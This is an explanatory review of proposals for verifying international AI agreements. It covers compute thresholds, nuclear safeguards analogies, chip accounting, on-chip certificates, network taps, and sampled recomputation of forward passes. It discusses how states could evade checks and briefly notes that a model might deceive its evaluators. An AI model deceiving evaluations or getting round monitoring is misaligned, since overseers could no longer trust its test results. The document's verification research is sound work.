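Scher and Thiergart don't think a ban on large training runs is the best rule. They would prefer, for example, that all frontier development follow a safety case, a structured argument, well supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe, perhaps with international approval. Another rule they consider more ambitious is a global pause until people understand advanced AI much better.

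The agreement uses a compute threshold because nobody yet knows how to sort future AI projects into dangerous and safe ones, so it can't define that distinction for inspectors to check. The size of a training run can be measured, and it currently has some relation to danger. The EU's AI Act and the 2023 U.S. executive order both used compute thresholds. Such a threshold may also be easier for governments that don't trust each other to accept, and if progress is very fast, it might slow a race enough to leave more time for safety work.

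The authors admit that the size of a training run will probably stop being a good enough proxy for danger. A large run with a sound safety case might be harmless, but the rule would still forbid it. Much of the danger could come from further training of an existing model or from how people use it, neither of which counts toward the original run. Algorithmic progress also shrinks the run needed to produce a dangerous model. The Institute for Law & AI calls cases like this "governance misspecification", in which careless drafting or new technology makes a legal proxy ineffective or counterproductive.

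A safety case would be harder to verify. If it relies on a filter that checks everything a model writes, for example, the verifier would have to know about every running copy of the model and confirm that each one uses the filter. Model weights are easy to copy, so Scher and Thiergart think the most promising approach is to confine the weights to a few closely monitored data centers, with security that holds even against the developer's own staff. A trusted data center could then repeat a sample of the filter's decisions.

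So the threshold stands in for the missing science and also avoids the need to track every copy of a model. If negotiators later replaced it with a safety case, they would need much of this additional machinery and would have to start work on the security early.

### What a list of violations leaves out

Starting from violations has the advantage of keeping the scheme close to a treaty's terms. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), for instance, proposes a compute threshold above which developers would have to have their models, information security and governance audited. In Wasil and colleagues' scheme, a run above the threshold without those audits is an unauthorized training run, and a negotiator can look up which methods might detect it. Naming violations also makes it easier to plan responses. Wasil and colleagues note that small-scale chip smuggling would call for a milder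 reaction than an illegal training run.

However, a treaty may not define the violation completely. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, includes numerical limits but explains that a real treaty might leave them out. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, left the specifics of inspections to agreements between each country and the IAEA. If a treaty omits such details, an inspector would need a later document to know what "unauthorized" means.

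The more serious objection is that nothing guarantees the list is complete. A state could build no unauthorized data centers and do no unauthorized training, but use a permitted model for weapons research that the other parties consider dangerous. All ten methods could work perfectly and find no violation. Wasil and colleagues leave unauthorized deployment to future work, along with checks on whether developers carried out required evaluations. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says verification should cover claims about both safety testing and how models are used at inference time. Scher and Thiergart cover evaluations, but they discuss inference only briefly, outside their three main goals.

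*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, by the legal scholars Martin and Kelly (2026), covers deployment as well as development. They argue that both can be constrained in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, they had already argued that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country.

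Omitting a violation is a bigger problem than omitting a verification method. In a LessWrong post about the paper by Wasil and colleagues, a co-author asked readers which methods the list lacked. A verifier without an eleventh method can still watch for both violations using the other ten, but if the paper missed a third violation, perhaps nobody is looking for it.

Compute accounting is somewhat better at revealing activity that nobody anticipated. If an operator can't explain 700,000 chip-hours, the gap is visible even when nobody has guessed what the chips were doing. A list of violations doesn't produce an unexplained remainder to investigate. Accounting can miss other problems, such as a permitted workload that turns out to be harmful. Baker and colleagues try to reduce the risk of omissions by dividing one overall claim into parts.

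A state that keeps every promise in a treaty has complied with it, so the gap lies more in the agreement than in the inspections. But this also limits how much these two schemes can help negotiators. They are useful for working out how to check a rule that somebody has already proposed, but less useful for deciding which rules an agreement needs. Scher and Thiergart say that they chose their goals mainly to illustrate the available methods.

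## Schemes adapted from nuclear safeguards

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any and report their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). For about two decades, the agency mostly checked the material in those reports, and it missed a weapons program that Iraq had left out of its reports. Several AI schemes, including the four-part one by Baker and colleagues, start from the reforms that followed.

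### Correct and complete declarations

In training slides, the IAEA explains that checking the correctness of a state's declaration gives assurance that the state hasn't diverted declared material, while checking the declaration's completeness gives assurance that the state has no undeclared material.

According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022), safeguards apply to all the nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, wherever the state controls them. But the standard agreement of 1972 gave inspectors good access to declared sites and little power to investigate anywhere else. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) collects experts' explanations for this gap. Negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find and report secret facilities. They also thought that most states couldn't build a complete fuel cycle on their own, and that nobody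 would accept inspectors with wider access.

Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon while under inspection, partly in buildings next to its declared facilities, and outsiders learned how far it had got only after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. A timeline by the U.S. Department of Energy (2021) records that in 1995 the IAEA's board reaffirmed that inspections should check whether states' declarations are complete as well as correct. In May 1997 the board approved a model for an Additional Protocol, which grew out of several years of IAEA work on detecting clandestine activities. States that adopt the protocol report more of their activities, including centrifuge manufacture. With some qualifications, inspectors may visit any location in the country and swab surfaces for traces of nuclear material.

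Checking that a state's declaration is complete is still harder than checking that it is correct. At declared sites, the IAEA aims for a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive material, and it treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as a significant amount. It has no comparable procedure for finding undeclared sites and depends heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies. Baker reports that for 2021, the agency was still evaluating whether undeclared material or activities existed in 60 of the 132 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol. A later count in Nuclear Engineering International was 62 of 136. An unfinished evaluation does not imply a violation, but a quarter of a century after the protocol was introduced, the agency could confirm that declarations were complete in only a little over half of the states that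 had accepted it.

Baker reviewed three kinds of nuclear agreement: nonproliferation treaties, limits on the American and Soviet (later Russian) arsenals, and test bans. The strongest widely used verification system for each kind has had no known major failure, although weaker predecessors did fail. This record is somewhat limited evidence, since few states have tested the strongest systems with a serious violation. Baker concludes that states could probably manage the foreseeable problems of verifying rules on very large training runs, if they prepare. They would need ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and a limited early system that they could strengthen later.

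### Twenty-four tools from the IAEA

Krawec's paper leaves aside the question of whether AI needs its own IAEA and looks at the agency's individual tools. Krawec lists 24 and sorts them by the agency's three streams of information: what states report, what inspectors collect, and other material such as news articles and tips about other states. For each tool she looks for a counterpart in two categories of AI activity, model development and compute. She then considers four kinds of feasibility:

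- Technical: how complex would the tool be to build?
- Institutional: does it need cooperation among many states, or could one party develop it alone?
- Political: who would be interested, willing and able to use it?
- Temporal: could it be ready within about a year, or would it take many years?

Her three worked examples received different overall ratings.

| IAEA tool | Possible AI counterpart | Feasibility | Main reason |
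|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source Information System | A public database of model releases, patents, chip shipments and news | High | Needs nobody's permission |
| Voluntary Reporting Scheme | Developers publish more about compute use, misuse and outside audits | Medium | Depends on developers' willingness |
| Physical Inventory Listing | Confidential lists of all the hardware in a data center | Low | Needs a central body that can demand the lists |

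The first tool takes little staff time. The IAEA's software collects news reports, journal articles, social media posts and other public material twice a day and labels each item with details such as the country and the relevant stage of the nuclear fuel cycle. Analysts then confirm or discard the items, which takes each of them five minutes to an hour a day. The second tool has a precedent in AI, because leading developers already publish "system cards" that describe a new model's capabilities and risks.

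These ratings measure how easily someone could introduce a tool today, not how much it would reveal. Neither the database nor voluntary reports could show that a declaration is complete, because the database would contain only what had become public and developers would choose what to report. The hardware list comes closer, because inspectors could compare it with what is in the building. Nuclear inspectors use such lists to check whether any material is missing.

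The low rating also assumes that no treaty exists, since Krawec gives it because no international body can currently make companies report their hardware. States that had negotiated limits on AI would presumably create such a body or check each other directly, so her ranking is a better guide to what researchers can do before an agreement than to what an agreement should contain.

### From two checks to four subgoals

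Baker returned to the subject in 2025 with Kulp, Marks, Brundage and Heim. They started with the IAEA's two checks and revised them until the scheme met three criteria: the parts, if all true, had to logically imply compliance; the scheme had to be flexible enough to represent existing proposals; and no part could be superfluous. They also interviewed 18 experts in fields such as computer security, hardware, machine learning and international relations, asking them to point out errors and omissions.

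The scheme covers rules about the models, data and code in large-scale AI, defined as work that takes thousands of high-end chips several months. A rule might require regular tests for dangerous capabilities, or a filter on what users can ask. The scheme does not necessarily cover a company's general cybersecurity or ownership. Chips at different sites count as one cluster if a single party controls them, so an operator can't avoid the rules by spreading them out.

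Verification has four subgoals, one for each way a prover can cheat on large-scale uses of compute. The prover can declare a use but describe it falsely, or declare a use truthfully even though it breaks the rules. It can also run an undeclared job on a cluster that the verifier knows about, or on one that the verifier doesn't.

| Subgoal | What the verifier has to establish | Evasion it guards against |
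|---|---|---|
| 1.A | Declared uses are accurate | Reporting a harmless job in place of the real one |
| 1.B | Declared uses have the required properties | Reporting a forbidden job truthfully and hoping nobody notices |
| 2.A | Declared clusters have no undeclared large-scale uses | Running a secret job in a known data center |
| 2.B | No undeclared large clusters exist that someone could use for violations | Building a secret cluster |

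Suppose a company declares a cluster of 20,000 chips and says it used them to train one model and serve another. For 1.A, the verifier checks that the company trained the first model as it described and that the second model produced the answers users received. For 1.B, it tests whether both models meet the safety rules. For 2.A, it checks whether the two jobs account for nearly all the work the chips did. For 2.B, it looks for other clusters.

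To see why success on all four implies compliance, take any large-scale use of AI compute by the prover:

1. If the use were undeclared, it would have run on either a declared cluster or an undeclared one. Subgoal 2.A rules out the first case and 2.B rules out the second, so the use must be declared.
2. By 1.A, the declaration describes what really happened.
3. By 1.B, what the declaration describes follows the rules. The use is therefore compliant.

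Compute accounting can reveal violations that nobody anticipated, because its reasoning does not depend on what the prover was trying to do. But if negotiators forgot to prohibit a dangerous use, a developer can declare it and pass all four checks.

Subgoal 1.A adapts the IAEA's check that declarations are correct, and 2.A and 2.B adapt its check that they are complete. Baker and colleagues added 1.B to catch declarations that are accurate but describe a violation. They also divide 2.B into clusters hidden inside known data centers and standalone clusters. Iraq had secret buildings beside its declared ones, which is a reason to take the first kind seriously.

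A prover could evade a threshold by splitting undeclared use between declared and secret clusters. Suppose the agreement ignores undeclared uses below 10 million chip-hours, and a prover hides 6 million in a declared cluster and 6 million in a secret one. Each amount is under the threshold, but the total exceeds it. Baker and colleagues suggest a lower threshold for each type of cluster, such as half the overall one. If each threshold is 5 million chip-hours, a prover can't exceed 10 million in total without exceeding at least one of them.

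### Six layers of evidence

The subgoals specify what a verifier has to establish, but not how. Baker and colleagues identified more than 20 methods, assessed how well each would work against a highly motivated major government, and grouped the most promising into the six evidence layers.

In the on-chip layer, the prover's own chips produce the evidence. This layer relies on secure boot, a feature that lets a chip run only approved system software. The software would make the chip sign a certificate for each job, showing which model, data and code the job used. The certificates serve 1.A, and also 2.A if the prover can't delete them or avoid creating them. For 1.B, the chip would run the verifier's tests in protected hardware and release only the results. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted an existing version of this protection with Anthropic and the organization OpenMined. For 2.B,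 chips would refuse to run work that breaks the rules, so a secret cluster would be useless to a cheater.

This layer gives the most direct view of the computation, but it relies on the suspect's hardware being secure. In 2020, researchers including a graduate student broke a certified Intel security module with a laptop. Flaws in a chip's circuits usually can't be fixed after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

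Two off-chip layers use separate devices that both sides have examined. In one, network taps record a random sample of the data passing between chips. Analysts check whether the traffic matches the declared job (1.A) and whether any of it points to an undeclared job (2.A). The best taps would record all communication between chips, which would require manufacturers to redesign the surrounding hardware.

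In the other layer, sensors measure things like power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals. The verifier looks for declared jobs that ran more slowly than necessary, chips that used more power than those jobs needed, or readings that don't match the pattern expected from those jobs. Any of these could indicate an undeclared job, so the sensors serve 2.A. They can't show whether the prover described a job truthfully, so this layer relies on recomputation for 1.A.

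For 1.B, both off-chip layers test the declared models on computers that the two sides trust. The verifier would supply and operate each computer, while the prover would control the room around it and limit what information leaves. For 2.B, one layer would track chips from factory to destruction, and the other would lock servers to prevent forbidden work. It doesn't matter much which layer gets which method.

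The remaining three layers depend on people, and each uses one method for all four subgoals. In a whistleblower program, employees could confidentially see some of what their employer declared and regularly meet the verifier in person. Interviews might expose inconsistencies between colleagues' accounts even if nobody meant to reveal anything. Intelligence agencies could look for violations without the prover's cooperation.

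| Layer | 1.A Accurate | 1.B Required properties | 2.A No undeclared uses | 2.B No undeclared clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip features | Signed certificates | Tests in protected hardware | Signed certificates | Chips that refuse forbidden work |
| Network taps | Analysis of traffic | Tests on trusted computers | Analysis of traffic | Chip tracking or locked servers |
| Analog sensors | Recomputation | Tests on trusted computers | Power and other readings | Chip tracking or locked servers |
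| Whistleblowers | Reports by staff | Reports by staff | Reports by staff | Reports by staff |
| Interviews | Staff accounts | Staff accounts | Staff accounts | Staff accounts |
| Intelligence | Spies and intercepts | Spies and intercepts | Spies and intercepts | Spies and intercepts |

A secret project would need a fair number of people to keep quiet. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta named 529 for Llama 3, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini. These lists probably leave out people who could also reveal something, such as data center builders. But if AI systems did more of the engineering, a state could more easily rely on a small, loyal team.

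States could also begin using these three layers soon, because whistleblower programs and interviews don't require new technology. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined prover could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on the hardware and the analysis.

The rows of the table are less independent than they look. Both off-chip layers run the same kind of test for 1.B, so a model that deceives one set of evaluators might deceive the other. Under 2.B, locks depend on a search for chip factories and perhaps older clusters, and Baker and colleagues expect that search to rely on people and satellite images. If it missed a warehouse full of old chips, chip tracking and both kinds of lock could all fail.

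The scheme includes another 15 methods only as supplements. Each has a narrow scope or an obvious way around it, though evading one may expose the prover to another. For example, an operator could hide a data center from satellites by building it underwater, but few companies know how to do that, and involving any of them would add potential informants. Another supplement is to check whether claims are plausible. An AI company that claimed to have spent $1 billion of compute on weather simulations would attract suspicion.

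This list includes Krawec's highest-rated tool, the collection of public information, and inspections of suspect sites, which are much more important in nuclear verification. The two papers don't contradict each other, because Krawec asked what people could build soon, while Baker and colleagues asked what would withstand a state trying to cheat.

### The weakest subgoal

As with target layers, the chance that a regime detects a violation is roughly the chance at its weakest subgoal. Within a subgoal, independent methods combine in the same way as independent evidence layers, even if some are better than others:

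P(detection) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The figures in the following example are invented. The last column assumes that the prover has recruited a small, loyal team, which makes both whistleblowers and intelligence useless.

| Subgoal | Technical methods | Methods that rely on people | Detection if all are independent | Detection if people reveal nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.A | Recomputation, 80% | Whistleblowers, 50% | 90% | 80% |
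| 1.B | Evaluations, 70% | Whistleblowers, 50% | 85% | 70% |
| 2.A | Power sensors, 60%; network taps, 60% | Whistleblowers, 50% | 92% | 84% |
| 2.B | Chip tracking, 40% | Intelligence, 50% | 70% | 40% |
| Whole regime | | | 70% | 40% |

If the methods are independent, the chance of detection at 2.B is 1 − 0.6 × 0.5, or 70 percent, which is also the figure for the whole regime. Spending more on power sensors wouldn't raise it, even if they became perfect. The verifier would do better to extend the whistleblower program to the firms that build and maintain data centers. If that adds another independent method with a 50 percent chance of detection, the figures for 2.B and the whole regime both rise to 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 85 percent.

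Now suppose that these three methods sometimes fail together. In 30 percent of cases the prover hides its cluster so well, with unregistered chips and a trusted staff, that none of them has any chance. In the other 70 percent, they work independently and somewhat better than before, so that each still has the same overall chance of 40 or 50 percent. Their chances in those cases are 0.4/0.7, 0.5/0.7 and 0.5/0.7, or about 57, 71 and 71 percent. Detection at 2.B is then:

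0.7 × (1 − 0.43 × 0.29 × 0.29) ≈ 67 percent

So the overlap lowers the verifier's result by about 18 percentage points, although no single method has become worse. Adding more methods with the same blind spot can't raise the result above 70 percent. To exceed that, the verifier would need a method that sometimes works when the others don't, even if that method is weak on its own.

The weakest-subgoal rule is approximate because it assumes that the prover knows where detection is least likely and can cheat there with no more effort than elsewhere. It also ignores that a prover could split a violation between subgoals. Suppose a half-sized violation has a 30 percent chance of detection at 2.A and a 40 percent chance at 2.B. A prover who commits both faces a risk of 1 − 0.7 × 0.6, or 58 percent, which is less than the 70 percent in the table. If the smaller violations were as easy to detect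 as the full-sized ones, splitting would increase the risk.

The nuclear record fits the rule well. Baker found no state that had tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under the standard NPT safeguards. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all pursued weapons by building secret facilities instead. If inspectors have a 90 percent chance of catching diversion at declared sites, the main effect may be that cheaters use undeclared ones.

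Detection is yes-or-no in these examples, but much real evidence is ambiguous. For example, a power reading may look strange for an innocent reason. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier first ask for an explanation, then investigate the particular site or team more closely. If doubts remain, it could demand more intrusive checks or ask the prover to temporarily switch off some of its clusters. Nuclear inspectors escalate similarly. When a facility's records don't add up, they may have the operator stop a process line and recount everything.

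### Rules that need fewer subgoals

The four subgoals are for verifying broad claims, such as a claim that none of a country's large-scale AI breaks the rules. Baker and colleagues show that a verifier can skip some of the subgoals when a rule is narrower.

A cap on how much compute a party may own needs only the party's declaration of its clusters and 2.B, because what the chips do doesn't matter. Rules that require a company to do something, such as serving users the model it claims to serve, need only 1.A.

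A ban on certain kinds of AI development falls in between. The verifier could first separate the compute used for development from the rest, perhaps with help from cloud providers, and then examine only the development jobs in detail. For a ban on certain kinds of deployment, it could examine only the deployment jobs in detail.

A rule that needs fewer subgoals isn't always easier to verify. Verifying an ownership cap depends entirely on finding secret clusters, even though the cap looks like the simplest rule. That search is the part of verification most like the problem that defeated inspectors in Iraq. Rules that require something to happen are easier to verify because inspectors don't have to confirm that nothing has been hidden. They are also less useful to a government that mainly fears what a rival might be doing in secret.

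### Whether the analogy holds

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the nuclear comparison in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that AI has no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium, which a nuclear weapon requires and suppliers can withhold. Chips come closest, but smugglers have taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to China despite export controls, and the few companies that dominate production may eventually lose their lead. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a developer needs, and anyone can copy a finished model.

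This is a strong argument against trying to keep AI out of other countries' hands, which Horowitz and Kahn mainly oppose, but a weaker one against verification. An export control fails when the wrong buyer gets the chips, while a verifier only needs to find out where the chips went, and under an agreement the buyer's government would have promised to report them. Smuggling still makes verification harder, because smuggled chips are the most likely to be missing from a declaration. The falling need for compute is a problem for both export controls and verification.

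Daley accepts the comparison within limits, calling it "methodological, not strategic." His example of an AI agreement includes a form of inventory check, in which a joint secretariat compares records of chip use with lists of chips. He doubts that the motives behind nuclear agreements apply to AI. Some nuclear agreements worked partly because the two sides accepted parity and knew that each could destroy the other. A state that expects a lead in AI to give it a lasting monopoly may have no similar reason to hold back.

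Other critics focus on what inspectors would measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear verification uses physical measurements that experts can compare with objective standards. No similar measurement can detect beforehand that an AI system will cause harm. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) adds that nuclear programs have a clear line between civilian and military use, which AI lacks. A country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing plutonium, and the United States has arrangements on these terms with nearly 50 countries.

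The distinction is less sharp than this suggests because, as Baker notes, operators can rearrange centrifuges that make reactor fuel to produce material for weapons. But the objection is right about a weakness in 1.B. A verifier can confirm that a model scored below a limit on an agreed test while experts still disagree about whether the score means the model is safe, and counting chips more carefully would not resolve that disagreement.

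Baker thinks that inspectors could adapt nuclear accounting to chips, using serial numbers, cameras, seals and random visits. Advanced chips come from fewer suppliers than uranium does. Baker roughly estimated that inspections would cost about as much as nuclear ones or less, if they covered only very large-scale development in data centers. The IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022. However, Baker's estimate dates from 2023, and estimated shipments of Nvidia's H100 rose from half a million that year to between 1.5 and 2 million in 2024.

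Accounting for chips uses much the same arithmetic as accounting for nuclear material. If a data center starts the year with 20,000 chips, receives 6,000, sends 1,500 to another declared site and destroys 500, it should have 24,000 left. If inspectors find only 23,400, the operator has to explain what happened to the other 600.

Eight kilograms of plutonium may be enough for a bomb, so nuclear inspectors have to keep track of even small amounts. A regime aimed at clusters of thousands of chips could tolerate the loss of a few hundred, at least until better algorithms made that many dangerous. But hidden chips are harder to find than hidden nuclear material. Uranium gives off radiation, and enriching it scatters particles that inspectors can detect some distance away. Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI.

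A larger difference is that a state has to remove nuclear material from its declared stock to put it in a weapon, which leaves a shortage that inspectors can find. A chip, however, can be used for a forbidden training run for a month without leaving its rack, so the inventory would still balance. A count of chips can therefore support 2.B, but 2.A also requires an account of how the chips were used.

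## Schemes that treat the computation as the thing to check

A verifier can account for how chips were used by treating each computation as a verification target. Training a model, testing it and serving it to users are all computations, in which chips apply code to inputs and produce outputs. Many rules about AI can be restated as rules about which computations may run. A verifier who could check computations in general might therefore use the same equipment for many agreements.

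| Ordinary rule | The same rule about computations |
|---|---|
| No training run above a limit | All the jobs that adjust one model's weights must together stay below the limit |
| No training on certain biological data | No training job may take those data as input |
| No deployment of untested models | Any job that serves a model must use weights that passed the tests |
| No use of AI for fraud | No job may produce output that serves a fraud |

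A verifier can apply the rule on untested models mechanically, by comparing the weights in use with an approved list. The limit on training is harder to apply, because an operator could spread a run over several sites and months, and the verifier would have to work out which jobs belonged to the same model. To apply the rule on fraud, someone has to judge the purpose of a text. Other agreements, such as a cap on how many chips a country may own, aren't about computations.

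### Snapshots of a training run

An early version of this idea covered only training. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Shavit wanted to give governments high confidence that nobody had used large numbers of AI chips for a training run that broke agreed rules. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) The design has three parts:

1. Each chip's firmware, its built-in low-level software, occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory, in a form that an inspector can retrieve later.
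2. The developer keeps a record of each training run that is detailed enough to prove how the run produced those weights.
3. Governments monitor the chip supply chain, so that nobody can build up a large stock of untracked chips.

A snapshot shows that a chip held some model, but not how the developer trained it. The record explains the training, and a developer with no record to match a snapshot has failed to account for that model. Neither helps if the run took place on chips that inspectors don't know about, so the design needs the third part.

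The snapshots can be infrequent because a large run uses many chips. If a forbidden run used 1 percent of a country's AI chips and each of those chips saved at least one snapshot, the same sample of 300 chips that would probably reveal missing chips would probably also reveal the run, even months after it ended.

It is harder to show that the record is true, because a cheater might invent a harmless training history that seems to lead to the same weights. Computer scientists call this the proof-of-learning problem, and Shavit's design depends on solving a new variant of it.

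Later designs kept the general approach, in which a device automatically records what the chips do, the developer has to explain the record, and inspectors check samples without learning trade secrets. They also cover inference, because a state can misuse a permitted model without training anything. And they rely less on new features inside the chips, since rivals would struggle to agree that a chip has no hidden functions.

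### Planning for a difficult case

*Verification for International AI Governance*, the 2025 report by Harack and colleagues at Oxford and elsewhere, calls these requirements "computational rules" and treats them as the central problem in verifying AI regulation. Even good intelligence services are unlikely to provide reliable, continuous information about everything a rival's data centers compute, so verification requires the rival's cooperation.

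The Oxford team deliberately made four pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers can train a large model across many separate data centers with little loss of efficiency, so a verifier has to cover small sites as well as large ones.
- Algorithms may improve quickly.
- Militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
- Treaties may apply detailed rules even to that secret work.

A system that works under these assumptions should also work in easier conditions. Baker and colleagues, by contrast, limit their regime to workloads that run on thousands of chips.

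The assumption about separate data centers now looks realistic, since Google had already trained Gemini 1.5 across several of them when the report came out. Rahman (2026) warns in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that developers who dislike regulation could arrange their hardware to avoid the rules on registration and monitoring.

The team is less pessimistic about politics, and its conclusions depend on states making a serious effort to build the system. The team also leaves states to decide whether to regulate gaming cards. Exempting them would make an agreement much easier to implement but leave a significant share of AI work unregulated, at least at first.

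### Which agreements states could verify

Harack and colleagues sort possible agreements into five families by what states would have to verify. They judge an agreement that starts today separately from one that follows five years of serious preparation.

| Family | Example | Verifiable today? | After five years of effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
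| Transfer resources | Sharing AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources | Joint work toward an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detecting and responding to computational emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate | Rules on data center computations | No | Yes |
| Regulate | Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Transfers are politically limited because a state that gives chips to another can confirm that they arrived but can't be sure the recipient won't use them against it. Pooling is easier because a shared institution normally gives its members enough information to see whether anyone is misusing the resources. The team cites as a precedent the European Coal and Steel Community, which dealt with materials central to its members' security and prosperity.

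The report's finding that states could verify many agreements today therefore applies mostly to sharing and cooperation. A government that wants to restrict what a rival trains or deploys would have to wait until the preparation is done. The forecast that five years would be enough deserves less confidence than the finding on pooling, because nobody has yet built such a system at scale, while pooling has historical precedents.

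### A data center that both sides verify

The system that Harack and colleagues propose for data centers has two main components: special-purpose devices in each data center's network, and a separate neutral data center for confidential checks. Suppose an agreement says that any deployed model must first pass a test of whether it helps people make biological weapons. Verification would work as follows:

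1. Both sides inspect the prover's data center and then monitor it, so that the prover can't secretly rewire it or add other networking equipment.
2. The network devices compute cryptographic commitments (such as hashes) to the data that pass through them, including the model's code and weights.
3. The verifier receives the commitments, while the prover keeps the data.
4. The prover later sends the data to the neutral data center, which both sides have built and guard together. Software there computes the commitments again. If they don't match, the prover has submitted something else.
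5. The verifier sends its secret test questions to the same place.
6. The neutral center runs the test and releases only the result. The verifier never sees the weights, and the prover never sees the questions.

In another version, the AI chips produce the commitments themselves in protected hardware. Some leading chips already have this feature, so states could introduce it quickly, but the team wants more research on whether it can withstand extremely sophisticated attacks. States could also use both versions at once, so that a hidden flaw in the chips would not be enough to falsify the commitments from the network.

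Adding new verification features to AI chips would be slower. It might need the cooperation of companies such as Nvidia and Huawei, and the new chips would take several years to become a meaningful share of the total. Examining the full structure of a leading-edge chip also destroys it. The network devices are simpler, so older factories could make them while both sides watched. According to the report, some of these devices might take only several months to design, build and install, but many questions remain about the cost, difficulty and duration of covering all network traffic at scale. The estimate is therefore more believable for the devices than for the complete system.

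The neutral center requires the prover to expose its model to tests the prover hasn't seen, so a verifier could write a test whose result reveals something about the model that the agreement was supposed to keep secret. Harack and colleagues suggest "meta-evaluations", which would show that a private test does what its owner says. States would also have to decide where to put the center, since the host might gain an advantage if the agreement collapsed.

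Militaries may still not want inspectors near their computers. The report suggests studying data centers in shipping containers, which inspectors could verify before the owner moved them to undisclosed locations. States could also agree to check secret computations only after a delay.

### Separate chips for each side

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) also uses commitments and later checks, but he doubts that rivals could ever trust the same powerful processors. He published the paper, a working draft for MIRI, partly so that experts would point out mistakes.

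Cankaya draws part of his case from nuclear disarmament. Researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust to inspect warheads, and they succeeded only with extremely simple chips. He also cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by altering the chemical treatment of its silicon. They added no circuits and left the layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal the sabotage.

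This is a bigger difficulty for Oxford's neutral data center than for its network devices. A device that only computes commitments can be very simple, but running a frontier model requires powerful chips. The Oxford team considers verifying or jointly manufacturing such chips an open problem.

Cankaya's alternative is for each side to use its own computers and compare the results. The two sides then have to agree only on components simple enough to inspect, such as optical splitters, which copy a signal through fused strands of glass fiber, and data diodes, which let information flow in only one direction. *If you can't trust then verify*, a plain-language account of the design, calls it the "Glass Perimeter". A related paper that Cankaya co-wrote, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, applies the principle to network taps by having processors that are not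 mutually trusted check each hash.

Cankaya wants the system to fit existing AI hardware, be ready within weeks or months, and cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 percent. It also has to support many rules, including keeping an AI system's written reasoning understandable to its human supervisors, reporting systems during and after training, deploying only approved systems, and banning uses such as covert influence campaigns.

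Compute totals would reveal little about whether a state was following these rules. Cankaya therefore wants evidence that can identify every forward pass, which is a single run of a model from input to output. A chatbot needs roughly one forward pass for each token it writes.

### Following one forward pass

Imagine that a user sends a question to a chatbot, which runs on a pod of a few hundred AI chips. The pod's only permitted connection to the outside is a monitored cable. The first four steps happen automatically for all traffic:

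1. The question enters through the cable. The model performs a forward pass to produce the first token of its answer, then repeats the process for each later token. The answer leaves through the same cable.
2. A network tap receives a copy of the traffic and computes hashes of groups of data packets. It doesn't know which packets belong to the question, and it handles file transfers in the same way.
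3. The hashes leave through equipment that the prover controls, which removes any hidden signals in the light or its timing. A splitter returns a copy to the verifier's tap, so that the tap can confirm that the prover forwarded the hashes unchanged.
4. Both sides store the hashes. The prover recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure the tap isn't leaking anything else. It keeps the original data and writes a manifest, which states what each group of hashes represents.

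The remaining steps happen only if the verifier later selects this part of the traffic:

5. The verifier sends a request through a one-way link to an audit room inside the prover's data center.
6. The prover supplies the question, the answer, the model and any technical details needed to repeat the computation.
7. Each side has its own small, secure computer in the room. These computers check the data against the stored hashes and have AI chips run the forward passes again. The AI chips never see the original answer, so a compromised one can't simply copy it.
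8. If the results match, software checks whether the job was inference or training, whether the model was an approved one, and whether the answer served a banned purpose.
9. The two secure computers compare their conclusions and release a short verdict only if they agree.

The confidential data never leave the building. If the prover can't produce data that match a hash, it fails the check immediately. If the repeated computation gives a different answer, or the two computers disagree, the parties have to investigate. Even a deliberate malfunction could reveal one bit of information to the verifier, so Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on how many faults they will tolerate.

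The verifier can also recheck old records with new software, so a cheater would have to fool both today's checks and any developed while the records remain available.

The system relies on all communication passing through the taps. A prover might try to bypass them by sending signals over radio or power lines. Cankaya thinks defenders should aim to keep such hidden channels below kilobits per second, which is much easier than eliminating them. At 1 kilobit per second, sending a 1-terabyte model out of the building would take about 250 years, but sending a page of 3,000 characters would take 24 seconds. The limit would therefore be much better at preventing someone from smuggling out a large model than its answers.

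### What a random sample can rule out

Repeating every forward pass would roughly double the computing needed, so the verifier repeats only a random sample. If n random checks find no violations, the verifier can be 95 percent confident that less than about 3/n of the traffic breaks the rules. With 10,000 checks, the limit is about 0.03 percent, whatever the size of the data center. The same arithmetic applies to inspectors looking for missing chips.

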